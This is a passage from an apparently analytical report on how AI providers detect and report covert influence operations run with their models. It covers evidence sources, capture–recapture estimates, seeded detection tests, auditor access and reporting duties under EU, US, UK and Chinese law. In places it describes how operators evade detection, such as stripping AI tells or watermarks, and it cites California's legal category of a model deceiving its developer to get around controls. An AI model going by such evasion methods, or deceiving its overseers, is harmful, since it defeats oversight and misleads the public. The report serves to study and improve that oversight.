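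Anthropic's investigation began with this tip, so the two investigations were not independent. Anthropic also cites All Eyes on Wagner for the station's Wagner funding, so the two count as one source for that claim. The leaked budgets are a better source, because several news organisations have examined them. Forbidden Stories' *Propaganda Machine* reports a budget of nearly $100,000 for May 2024, part of it for running the station. The station has dismissed an earlier Forbidden Stories investigation as "false allegations".

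Each kind of evidence also covers a different part of the case. The budgets show who paid for the radio station, at least in 2024. The invoices show who probably paid for the subscriptions, but a €20 bill doesn't show what the customer did with the model. Only the companies' logs can show that. OpenAI saw translation and research, while Anthropic saw employment contracts, radio scripts and forged government documents. Someone who had read only OpenAI's description would have thought the case was minor.

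Outsiders can also test how important the operation was. Anthropic rated it Category Four because Radio Lengo Songo broadcast the content daily and local news outlets carried it. But if Politology funds the station, those broadcasts don't count as amplification by the media. Coverage elsewhere may also have been paid for. The leaked files list 39 articles in African regional media about one earlier target, at a total cost of $22,750, or nearly $600 each. To justify the rating, Anthropic would need to show that outlets Politology did not pay had picked up the material. However, an FM station reaches people who will never see a fake account on X, so the operation may matter more than a stricter rating would suggest.

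The earlier target was Joseph Figueira, a consultant for an American aid organisation. Wagner men seized him in May 2024, and within days Radio Lengo Songo called him an American spy. He described beatings and death threats, received a ten-year sentence, and was released on humanitarian grounds in April 2026. Nothing connects his case to Claude, but it shows why it mattered that Claude refused the same network's requests to name people as militants. Nobody could have learned this from Anthropic's logs alone.

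### What missing indicators cost

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about thirty organisations, and that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. This was espionage, not an influence operation, but the argument over the report applies to both. The report named no victims. It also gave no malicious domains, server addresses or file signatures, so defenders could not search their own networks for the same intruders. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, was among those who objected, and some critics dismissed the report as marketing.

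Anthropic may have had good reasons to leave the indicators out, such as protecting victims or a continuing investigation. But without them, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic was being cautious or had exaggerated its findings. Organisations that the attackers had breached without Anthropic's knowledge also had no indicators to check their systems for.

The September 2026 report is easier to check. For one group of Russian hackers, Anthropic named the malicious programs, including PowerChrome and GiftDrop, and published technical indicators. It also noted that two months earlier Microsoft had described how the group attacked hotel guests through the WiFi. A security team can compare the two accounts with its own records.

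But indicators would not have settled the whole dispute. A server address can help show that an intrusion happened, but not whether a person or a model issued the commands. The September report says AI agents did "nearly all of the work" in one data theft, and outsiders can't check that claim any better than they could check the 80 to 90% figure. Influence reports have the same limit. Published domains can confirm that a fake news network exists, but the claim that one employee with Claude did the work of a whole editorial team depends on evidence that only Anthropic holds.

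### Estimating how many operations a provider missed

Capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake, could in principle also estimate how many influence operations a provider has missed. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back. They then make a second catch and estimate the total from the share of those fish that have marks.

Suppose a provider finds 40 operations in a year. Outside investigators, working separately, find 30 that used the provider's model, and 12 operations are on both lists. The provider has found 12 of the outsiders' 30, or 40%. If it found the same share of all operations, its 40 cases are 40% of the total, so there were about 100:

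40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The two lists contain 58 different operations, which leaves about 42 that nobody found. Even if every assumption holds, the overlap is only 12 operations, so chance could change the estimate considerably. A standard 95% interval for the total runs from roughly 65 to 130 operations.

The assumptions matter more than chance. The table shows how the estimate changes when someone corrects one error in the original count.

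| What the original count got wrong | Corrected calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 × 30 ÷ 12 | 100 |
| The provider found four of the 12 shared cases only because outsiders tipped it off | 36 × 30 ÷ 8 | 135 |
| Two more operations were on both lists under different names | 40 × 30 ÷ 14 | 86 |
| Ten of the outsiders' 30 operations had used another company's model | 40 × 20 ÷ 12 | 67 |

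Shared leads make the simple estimate too low because they increase the overlap without showing that the provider's own search works well. This happens often: in the STOIC, STORM-2035 and Central African cases, at least one company learned of the operation through someone else's work. A useful count would therefore have to record where each lead came from.

Careless operations make the estimate too low, as tips do, because they are easier for everyone to find. Suppose there are 200 operations, 50 careless and 150 careful. The provider finds 30 careless and 10 careful ones, and outsiders find 20 careless and 10 careful ones. If the two searches are otherwise independent, about 13 operations will be on both lists. The formula then gives an estimate of just over 90, less than half the true number. The estimate will instead be too high if the provider looks mainly at English-language accounts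 and the outsiders mainly at African radio, because few operations will be on both lists.

The hardest problem is that outsiders seldom know which model an operation used. Operators sometimes reveal the model by mistake, as when an Iranian site that OpenAI reported in 2024 published ChatGPT's reply among the tags on an article. The leaked Politology invoices are another exception. But the operations identified through such slips are the careless ones. Writing style is a poor guide, partly because operators can remove the familiar signs of AI. OpenAI found a scam network asking ChatGPT to take out the long dashes that many people associate with AI. Apparent proof can also be fake. The deceptive activity that drew the most attention in OpenAI's October 2024 report was a hoax about the use of AI, involving a supposed Russian troll.

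The provider could help by searching its logs for text from operations that outsiders have found. But sharing that text would also alert the provider to operations it may have missed. Both sides should therefore give a third party dated lists of the operations they have found before comparing them, so that the provider gets credit only for what it had already found. The resulting estimate would still be rough and probably too low, but no provider has published anything better.

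### Testing with imitation operations

A seeded test avoids much of this uncertainty because the testers know which operations they planted. They get authorisation from someone senior at the provider, run harmless imitation operations on its service, and count how many its investigators find. The investigators don't know which accounts belong to the test.

If a provider finds 45 of 60 imitation operations run by outside testers, its detection rate is 75%. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 60), or about 11 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 64% to 86%. With 15 operations, the margin would be about 22 points. Halving the 11-point margin would take 240 operations.

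The overall detection rate depends on which kinds of operation the testers choose to imitate. Suppose 40 of the 60 test operations were careless and the provider found 38 of them, while 20 were careful and it found 7. It found 75% overall, but 95% of the careless operations and 35% of the careful ones. If two thirds of real operations are careful, the provider would find about 55% of them. Nobody knows the real mix, so testers should publish the rate for each type.

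The test should also include some legitimate users, such as imitation campaign offices and marketing agencies. A provider could find all 60 operations by flagging everyone who writes about politics, and it would score well unless the test also counted false positives. The test also needs a time limit, because finding an operation after six months of daily articles should count for less than finding it in the first week.

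A safe imitation of an influence operation can't be completely realistic. Testers should not post propaganda where real people will read it, impersonate anyone, approach real voters, or create material that could cause harm if it leaked. But investigators normally confirm an operation by finding its posts on public platforms, so a test that posts nothing lacks some of the evidence they rely on. Invented countries and candidates would be safer than real ones, but they might make the test easy to recognise.

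*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partial solution, which is to place AI agents in an artificial social network that copies a real platform's connections, posting rhythms and recommendation system, and use the results to improve detectors. The posts would never reach the public. A provider's investigators could search this network as they would search X, but they would know it was a test unless someone mixed its posts with real ones in their usual tools.

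Someone who knows about the test must also be ready to stop it if investigators link a test account to an innocent customer, or prepare to send the account's details to other companies or the police. At the end, the testers should delete the material and tell the investigators which accounts were theirs, so that the test doesn't appear in a threat report as a real case. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has included the result of such a test in its threat reports.

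### Who should see the records

Some questions can only be answered from a provider's own records. The table compares five ways to give outsiders access to those records or to information about them.

| Arrangement | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted researchers study data from banned accounts | Whether the evidence supports the published account | Operations whose accounts the provider never banned |
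| An auditor examines records in confidence | Whether the attribution is sound, and which confirmed cases the provider left out | Operations that the provider never suspected |
| A regulator inspects the records | The same, without the provider choosing the inspector | Whether the regulator has its own political reasons for what it asks or publishes |
| The law protects whistleblowers | Whether staff knew of a case that managers dropped or delayed | How often this happens |
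| A shared observatory compares cases | Whether reports from different companies describe the same operation | Cases that nobody submits |

Social media companies have already given researchers data on operations the companies removed. In October 2018, Twitter released more than 10 million posts from accounts it had linked to Russian and Iranian operations, and it published further archives over the next few years. Researchers could use the archives to study questions that a company's summary could not answer. Schroeder and colleagues cite a study of the Russian campaign on Twitter around the 2016 US election. It found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and it found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. No model provider has released data that would support a comparable study.

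A company can withdraw voluntary access when it is most useful, such as under a new owner or during a difficult election. Twitter moved to a system for vetted researchers in 2022, and the releases stopped after Elon Musk bought the company that October. In May 2024, Franklin and colleagues urged technology companies to make it easier for researchers to trace operations across services. Three months later, Meta closed CrowdTangle, which many of those researchers used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram, and offered a more restricted replacement. Meta published its threat reports quarterly until May 2025 and has published them less often since.

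Public promises don't solve this problem. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on safety commitments the companies had made since 2023, using their public documents up to the end of 2024. The average was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. But a company could score badly because it had done nothing or because it had published nothing, and the White House had set up no way to tell which. The researchers recommend commitments that the public can verify. For threat reports, that would mean agreeing in advance what evidence the provider will keep and who may examine it.

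Providers should limit what they share with researchers, because even a banned operator's conversations contain other people's private information. The MEK-linked group that impersonated an activist analysed about 52,000 messages, including conversations with people inside Iran, and releasing those conversations could endanger those people. Researchers can do useful work with less, such as the text that operators posted publicly, when the model produced it, and when the accounts opened and closed. An auditor could check the more sensitive evidence on the provider's premises and publish only a conclusion.

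Checking for omissions raises a harder privacy problem, because the auditor has to look at people nobody suspects. If 2,000 of a service's 100 million accounts belong to influence operations, an auditor sampling at random would have to go through the private conversations of about 50,000 people, on average, to find one such account. Sampling the leads that investigators closed without action makes more sense. The auditor could see whether investigators dismissed real operations, or whether commercial interest affected which cases they published. Seeded tests can then cover operations that never produced a lead, without anyone reading an innocent user's conversations.

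Where the law lets a regulator inspect a provider's files, the provider has less control over which ones an outsider sees. But a government may be the client or the target of the operation under investigation, and the Malaysian regulator was a prospective customer. An inspector therefore needs to be independent of ministers as well as the provider, and should see users' identities only when a specific question requires it.

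Whistleblowers can reveal what a provider knew and chose not to act on. Sophie Zhang, a data scientist at Facebook, found in 2018 that thousands of fake accounts and pages were boosting the president of Honduras. Facebook took most of a year to remove them, and the public learned of the delay only after she left and her internal memo reached the press in 2020. Outsiders could not have discovered the delay by matching domains and posts. But an employee can't report an operation the company never noticed. One person's account may also be wrong or incomplete, so an auditor should be able to check it against the company's records.

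Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, civil society groups and international institutions. It would agree on common standards of evidence, give vetted researchers controlled access to limited data, and combine technical signals with journalism and whistleblowers' reports. For serious cross-border incidents, an impartial international body would examine the claims and publish what it could verify.

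An observatory could also hold the dated lists that capture–recapture needs, with the source of each lead, and recognise sooner when two companies are reporting the same operator. Most of this would not require users' names. But the observatory would depend on what companies choose to send. The developers that currently publish nothing have little reason to join, and a provider that submits only its successes would make its detection look better than it is.

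## What the law already requires

No law in the European Union, the United States or the United Kingdom specifically requires a model provider to report a covert influence operation to an authority or publish anything about it. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their threat reports voluntarily. EU law comes closest to requiring providers to look for these operations, because developers of the most capable models have to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale manipulation. Otherwise, a provider has a duty only if the operation also involves something that another law covers, such as a customer under sanctions or a threat to someone's life.

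A hypothetical case helps compare the legal requirements. A provider in California discovers that a foreign government agency has been using its most advanced model to write posts for 200 fake social media accounts. Hardly anyone has read the posts, but the country they target votes in three weeks. The agency is not under sanctions, and nobody is in physical danger. The provider bans the agency's users the same day and then has to work out whom it is legally required to tell.

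### Serious incidents under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires these providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them (European Union, 2024).

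Whether our provider must report therefore depends on what a serious incident is. Under the definition that DLA Piper (2025) quotes, it is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of several harms:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
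- serious harm to property or the environment

Elections are not on the list. Both malfunctions and misuse by customers can count, because a recital that the Future of Life Institute reproduces refers to incidents caused by a model's "development or use". But the invented operation could qualify only as a breach of fundamental rights obligations. The provider would have to identify an EU obligation that the agency had broken, and posting under a false name doesn't obviously break one.

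An operation that compiled secret files on people would more likely count as a serious incident, because EU data protection law protects a fundamental right. The Emirati operator's files on members of the European Parliament might therefore have qualified, while a much larger operation that only posted comments might not, even though it could pose a greater risk to elections.

The Commission has not settled the point. Its September 2025 draft guidance on serious incidents covers high-risk AI systems and does not address the Article 55 duty (European Commission, 2025). In November 2025 it published a reporting form for general-purpose models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The form helps a provider that has already decided to report. A provider in doubt can report without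 admitting wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

Other parts of the Act relate to influence operations but don't require providers to find them. The Act classifies AI systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, but the main duties fall on whoever supplies a system for that purpose. If someone built the Malaysian election platform for use in Europe, the builder would have these duties, and a covert operator is unlikely to comply. The duties also don't apply yet, because amendments in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

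Providers must also mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them. Systems already on the market in August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. These marks could help a platform identify an operation's posts, but an operator can often remove the mark from a text by rewriting it.

### The Code of Practice and harmful manipulation

Providers can use the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on the most capable models, available on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, lists four risks that signatories must always assess. One is harmful manipulation, meaning the use of persuasion, deception or personal targeting to distort what whole populations or important decision-makers believe or do. The others are loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

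This definition fits the aim of most influence operations, but signatories have to set risk levels based mainly on what the model can do, and then decide whether the risk is acceptable. A provider might reasonably conclude that its model is no more persuasive than a competent copywriter. It would learn little from that about "Dark Clark", whose operators mostly wanted help with reports to their boss.

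Signatories must also monitor their models after release. The chapter lists 11 example methods, including watching social media for patterns of use and collecting information about breaches of the provider's rules. Signatories must take the list into account but don't have to use every method. The chapter does not clearly prohibit a company from relying on user feedback and outside evaluations without employing anyone to search for propagandists, but the company would need to justify that choice.

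*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the Act gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse of AI agents, while the Code demands extensive measures to prevent it.

The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. After learning of its model's involvement, a provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for a breach of fundamental rights obligations. If the invented case qualified as such a breach and the provider took all 15 days, the AI Office would learn of it six days before the vote. The final report would be due up to 60 days after the provider resolved the incident, possibly well after the new parliament had met.

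The first report must give the incident's start and end dates, the people affected, the model's part in it and the provider's response. OpenAI and Anthropic often leave the dates out of their published cases. But the reports sent to the AI Office would not help outside investigators, because the Code doesn't require anyone to publish them. Signatories publish only summaries of their safety frameworks and model assessments, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

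An operation that a provider stops early might instead be a "near miss", which the Code defines as a situation that could have become a serious incident but did not. The provider does not need to file a separate report on a near miss, but it may have to update the risk assessment it has given to the AI Office if the near miss seriously weakens the argument that the model is safe enough.

The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one relevant here. Meta refused to sign (Euronews, 2025), and TechInformed noted that the early list contained no Chinese companies. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act and demonstrate its compliance in some other way.

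The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its global annual turnover or restrict a model's sale. However, the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with providers as the Commission's first choice. A fine for failing to report a small influence operation seems unlikely when the legal definition is this uncertain.

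### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online intermediaries, such as social networks, hosts and search engines. Article 8 prohibits authorities from imposing on these services a general obligation to monitor the information they carry or to look for signs of illegal activity. Services may still investigate on their own initiative, and good-faith investigations do not by themselves remove their protection from liability for users' content. It is less clear how far Article 8 protects a chatbot that generates text instead of storing or transmitting it for others.

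The largest services have further duties. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first AI chatbot to be designated in this way, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million. The new duties apply from January 2027, so they would not yet cover an operation discovered today.

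OpenAI will then have to assess its service's risks to elections and public debate at least once a year, reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. Article 34 requires the assessment to consider intentional manipulation of the service, including "inauthentic use". This means fake accounts on a social network, but for ChatGPT it could reasonably include people using it to write for fake accounts elsewhere.

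But the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, and influence operators mostly use the chat function to write, translate and plan. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes it as unsettled whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately, but suggests that it may already count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. That reading would make the law far more useful against influence operations. If the Commission rejects it, OpenAI could focus on whether propaganda appears in ChatGPT's search answers and say much less about users who produce propaganda.

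Even the broader reading would require OpenAI to assess the general risk, not to report the 200 accounts. The first very large platforms published their initial assessments and audits about 15 months after their duties began. On the same schedule, OpenAI would publish ChatGPT's around April 2028, with confidential material removed.

The designation may help outsiders sooner by giving vetted researchers a legal right to request data for studying systemic risks and whether OpenAI's measures against them are adequate. A university could ask for records on banned influence accounts, for example. The request would still have to satisfy the regulator and protect users' privacy. The right covers only designated services, which do not include Claude.

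The DSA does contain one duty to report individual cases. Under Article 18, a hosting service that suspects a crime involving a threat to someone's life or safety must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities. If a chatbot counts as a hosting service for its users' conversations, this duty might cover an operator who tried to have real people attacked, but it would not cover the invented case.

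### California and New York

California's law on advanced AI, known as SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The name sounds broad, but the definitions in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) are narrow. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and an incident must be one of the following:

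- unauthorised access to, or changes to or theft of, a model's weights (its trained parameters) that results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The invented operation involves no stolen model, no loss of control and no model that deceived its developer. The only remaining category is catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have caused the harm by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by escaping control, or by acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

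A covert influence operation would normally fail this test however much damage it did. Suppose people planned a campaign and used a model to write fake news reports, which then started a riot in which 60 people died. The deaths would meet the numerical threshold, but the model's conduct would not fit any of the categories. The MEK-linked group came closer on one point, because its AI agent could work unsupervised, but impersonating an activist is not on California's list.

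If an incident qualifies, the developer has 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can submit reports too. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, though from 2027 the state will publish an annual summary without names. A large developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

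SB 53 also protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of the act itself. It probably would not protect an employee who reported that managers had done nothing about an influence case for months, because the delay would be neither a catastrophic risk nor a violation. Someone in Sophie Zhang's position at an AI company would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report suspected illegal activity.

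New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the normal reporting period to 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred. *Section 1422* (New York State Senate, 2026) also exempts the reports from disclosure and provides for annual summaries from 2028. But *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) uses almost exactly the same definitions as California's law. The invented operation falls outside both laws, so the shorter deadline would not apply to it.

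### Sanctions, election law and private conversations

American sanctions law can require a report, depending on who the customer is. US companies may not serve people or organisations on the Treasury's sanctions list unless an exemption or licence applies. A company that blocks a listed customer's property, such as a prepaid balance, or rejects a transaction because of sanctions must report this to the Treasury within ten business days.

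The Social Design Agency in Moscow is on the Treasury's sanctions list. If it used ChatGPT to run an influence operation, OpenAI might have to report a blocked payment but would have no duty to report the propaganda. The Treasury can impose civil penalties on a company that did not know its customer was listed, so providers have good reason to screen for listed customers. Confidently attributing an operation can also be uncomfortable for a provider, because it may establish that the provider has been serving a listed customer.

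US election law bars foreign nationals from spending money to influence American elections, and bars anyone from knowingly giving substantial assistance to such spending. A provider that found a foreign operation aimed at an American election and kept serving it could therefore be taking a legal risk, which is another reason not to watch the accounts for long before banning them. Banning them would normally be enough to comply, since these rules don't add a duty to report.

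Other rules restrict what a provider may disclose. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally prohibits companies that offer electronic communication or remote computing services to the public from disclosing the contents of customers' communications. Exceptions include the user's consent, a warrant, and protection of the company's own rights or property. There is also an exception for emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury, but an approaching election does not qualify.

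Congress wrote this law long before chatbots, and how far it protects conversations with them is unsettled. OpenAI and Anthropic quote users' prompts in their threat reports, so they presumably believe the law doesn't apply or an exception covers them. Sharing posts that the operator has already made public carries much less legal risk. A provider can therefore give a platform the domains and text it needs without handing over whole conversations.

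The law also treats American and foreign authorities differently. Where it applies, a provider needs an exception to give even basic account records to a US agency, but not to give them to a foreign regulator. In the Malaysian case, it might have allowed Anthropic to send account records, but not the operators' conversations, to the regulator. Privacy law elsewhere could still prevent a provider from sharing the records.

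In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers and report those who trained certain large AI models. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it in January 2025, and it does not appear to have issued a final version since. The rule might have helped investigators find out who rented a server, but it was aimed at companies that rent out computing power and would not have required OpenAI to check everyone who opened a ChatGPT account.

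### Federal bills and the fight over state laws

The bills before Congress would not fill this gap either. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would prohibit people from distributing certain deceptive AI-generated audio and video of federal candidates, but it would not cover most written comments. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would set up a federal programme to test advanced models. Neither appears to have passed, and both will lapse if they are not law when this Congress ends in January 2027.

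The federal government has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. A proposed moratorium on state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. That December, the White House issued an executive order that IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes as an attempt to limit these laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that New York's law conflicts with the administration's preference for a single federal standard.

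An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress. Both states also allow developers to comply through equivalent federal reporting rules. Striking down the two existing laws would change very little for influence operations, because neither law requires developers to report them. A broad federal ban would matter more if it prevented a state from passing a law that did require those reports.

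### Britain and China

Britain's National Security Act 2023 makes this kind of operation a crime. A person acting for a foreign power commits foreign interference if, for example, they misrepresent who they are to manipulate how people take part in politics. The maximum sentence is 14 years. The invented agency's staff would probably be guilty if the operation targeted a British election, but they would be unlikely to travel to Britain to stand trial.

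The Online Safety Act requires social networks and search services to assess the risk of foreign interference content on their services and take proportionate measures against it. Ofcom, the regulator, treats chatbots that search several websites as search services. But a search service's duty is mainly to keep illegal material out of search results, which does little to stop someone using a chatbot to write it. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the illegal content duties to all AI chatbots. The Act doesn't require companies to report foreign interference to Ofcom or the police, though it does require them to report child sexual abuse material.

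China has the most direct reporting duty. Under its rules on public generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a provider that discovers someone using its service for illegal activity must keep records, report the matter to the authorities and act against the user, for example by restricting or ending their access. This duty would probably cover a foreign operation aimed at people in China.

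China's reporting duty would be a poor safeguard against the Chinese government's own operations, since the reports go to that government. Chinese law also treats a good deal of ordinary political criticism as illegal, so the duty can expose dissidents as well as propagandists. A Chinese provider might have to report someone who used its model to write honestly about Tibet.

### Who must be told about the 200 accounts

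The table applies if the operation targets voters in the jurisdiction concerned and the provider's service is available there. It also depends on the provider having signed the EU's Code and on its chatbot being designated in the same way as ChatGPT.

| Law | Who must be told | Deadline | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably nobody; the AI Office if the case counts as a serious incident | 15 days | Nothing about the case |
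| EU Digital Services Act | Nobody about the case; the Commission receives a general risk assessment | Yearly, with duties from January 2027 | The assessment and audit, perhaps from April 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody | None (15 days for incidents that qualify) | Nothing |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nobody | None (72 hours for incidents that qualify) | Nothing |
| US sanctions law | Nobody; the Treasury if the agency were listed and the provider blocked its property or rejected a transaction | 10 business days | Normally nothing |
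| UK Online Safety Act | Nobody | None | Nothing about the case |
| China's generative AI rules | The authorities, if the use is illegal in China | No fixed number of days | Nothing |

The law in all of the Western jurisdictions therefore allows the provider to say nothing before the vote. The operation's low reach and small number of accounts matter little here. If the 200 accounts had reached ten million voters, the case for calling the operation a serious incident in the EU would be somewhat stronger, but California's and New York's definitions would still exclude it.

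The approaching election doesn't shorten any deadline either. A duty could arise only if the operator is under sanctions, there are secret files on Europeans, or somebody's life is threatened. A provider's lawyers would check for those first, though an election official would probably care more about the election date.

### Promises that companies have made

Companies have also made promises that no regulator enforces. In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed with the White House to share information with governments and one another about safety risks and attempts to get around safeguards. Nine more joined over the following year. The agreement could cover influence operations, but it set no deadlines and did not require companies to publish cases.

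Companies seem to have kept these promises unevenly. Wang, Huang and colleagues gave them an average score of 53%. Some companies do share information about influence operations, since OpenAI's warnings helped Anthropic find the Kenyan operator and Meta find the Burke Institute's accounts. If a developer publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it shares its findings privately or has none.

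In February 2024, 20 technology companies signed an accord in Munich, promising to try to detect and address deceptive AI content in that year's elections and to be open with the public about their work. The accord covered realistic fake audio, video and images of candidates and other important election figures, along with false information about how to vote. It did not cover ordinary political comments written by a model, which made up much of what OpenAI found that year. It included no outside audit, so the companies largely reported on their own performance.

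A wider group of developers promised in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. Most of the original 16 companies did so, though several missed the February 2025 deadline. Each company decides which risks its framework covers and can change them later. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks, saying it would deal with the problem through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework.

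OpenAI's decision was defensible, because investigations are more likely than laboratory tests to expose someone running fake accounts. But OpenAI now handles the problem through investigations whose results it can publish or withhold, rather than through a framework it had promised to publish. It still has to assess harmful manipulation under the EU's Code, which it signed three months after the decision.

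## How strong a duty to detect and report should be

In the invented case, a provider in most Western jurisdictions could legally ban the foreign agency's users and tell nobody before the vote. Legislators could keep the law as it is, require providers to report operations they know about, require reasonable efforts to find operations, or require a search of everyone's activity. For the largest providers, a duty to make reasonable efforts seems best, combined with a duty to report the operations they confirm. Smaller companies should probably have only the reporting duty.

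### Four strengths of duty

Under voluntary reporting, providers choose what to investigate and publish. Anthropic says it publishes cases because it has "a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse". Voluntary reporting adds no legal costs and gives the state no new access to private conversations, but companies that see no such responsibility can stay silent. American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed 30 AI companies and found that 60% of the American ones and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information on new risks from their products. Providers' written commitments are also limited. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave seven of 12 providers scores of 25% or less for information sharing. OpenAI scored 10% because its framework didn't specify what it would share, although in practice it shares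 more about influence operations than most providers.

A knowledge-triggered duty requires a provider to report an operation once it has confirmed one, but not to look for any. This would take little staff time. OpenAI publicly reports on about one operation a month, so if each notice took an employee a week, the work would fill less than a quarter of one person's year. But a company could avoid the duty by not looking for operations, and its lawyers might tell investigators to close a case before they confirm one.

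A duty of reasonable care requires proportionate steps to find operations. The provider might search for patterns from earlier cases, answer outside tips within a set time, and employ trained investigators. It would publish its general methods and yearly totals. A regulator would judge the whole system, so missing one operation would not by itself be a violation. A team of ten at $300,000 each would cost $3 million a year, which is little for OpenAI but could bankrupt a start-up. The duty could backfire if companies hired people to write compliance documents instead of investigating, or banned users they were unsure about to look diligent.

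A full monitoring duty requires a provider to search all its users' activity and makes it answerable for what it misses. The computing might be affordable. At the 2024 cost estimate for Clio, Anthropic's analysis tool, a service with 100 million conversations a day would spend about $18 million a year. But staff would have to review the many innocent accounts the search flagged, which would cost more. Hospitals and law firms would lose zero data retention, or keep it through an exemption that operators could try to use. The duty would give operators another reason to run a model themselves.

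The table applies each duty to the invented case.

| Duty | The provider confirms the operation | The provider ignores a credible tip | Nobody notices the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reporting | It may tell nobody | No violation | No violation |
| Knowledge-triggered duty | It must report | Probably no violation, because it confirmed nothing | No violation |
| Reasonable care | It must report | Probably a violation | No violation if its search was sound |
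| Full monitoring | It must report | A violation | A violation |

### The case for a duty

Providers can see an operation while its staff are still planning it, and they hold evidence that nobody else has. If OpenAI had banned the Burke Institute's users without telling Meta or the public, the institute might still be collecting followers on Facebook, and the scholars whose names it used might not know.

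Providers also profit from selling a general tool whose misuse harms other people. Governments often make factories measure their own pollution for the same reason, even when the pollution earns the factory nothing. This is a better argument than pointing to revenue from the misuse itself, which can be as small as Politology's €20 subscriptions.

A provider can also stop reporting whenever it likes, just as Twitter stopped releasing its archives under a new owner. Competition discourages reporting too, because a company that reports an operation gets headlines about Russians using its chatbot, while a competitor that never looks gets none. A duty that applied to both would remove this disadvantage.

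LawAI, a research institute that studies law and AI, argues more generally for mandatory incident reports because companies know much more than governments about what goes wrong with AI and may be reluctant to disclose it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no binding duty of this kind on model providers in the non-EU jurisdictions it compared.

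Most published operations reached few people, and an expensive duty would be hard to justify if the harm is small. But the published cases may not be typical, which supports requiring providers to report totals now and adding more intrusive requirements only if the totals show a need for them.

### Objections and replies

Most of what influence operators post would be lawful under their own names. The US constitution also protects anonymous political speech. In 1995 the Supreme Court sided with Margaret McIntyre, an Ohio woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. A duty to detect and report should therefore apply when one operator invents several supposedly independent people, whatever those people say. Schroeder and colleagues defend this approach for social media platforms because detecting coordination and false origins doesn't require anyone to decide what is true.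 The approach works well for LKM's invented newsrooms but badly for a party whose 300 real volunteers post the same AI-written text, and the duty should not cover those volunteers.

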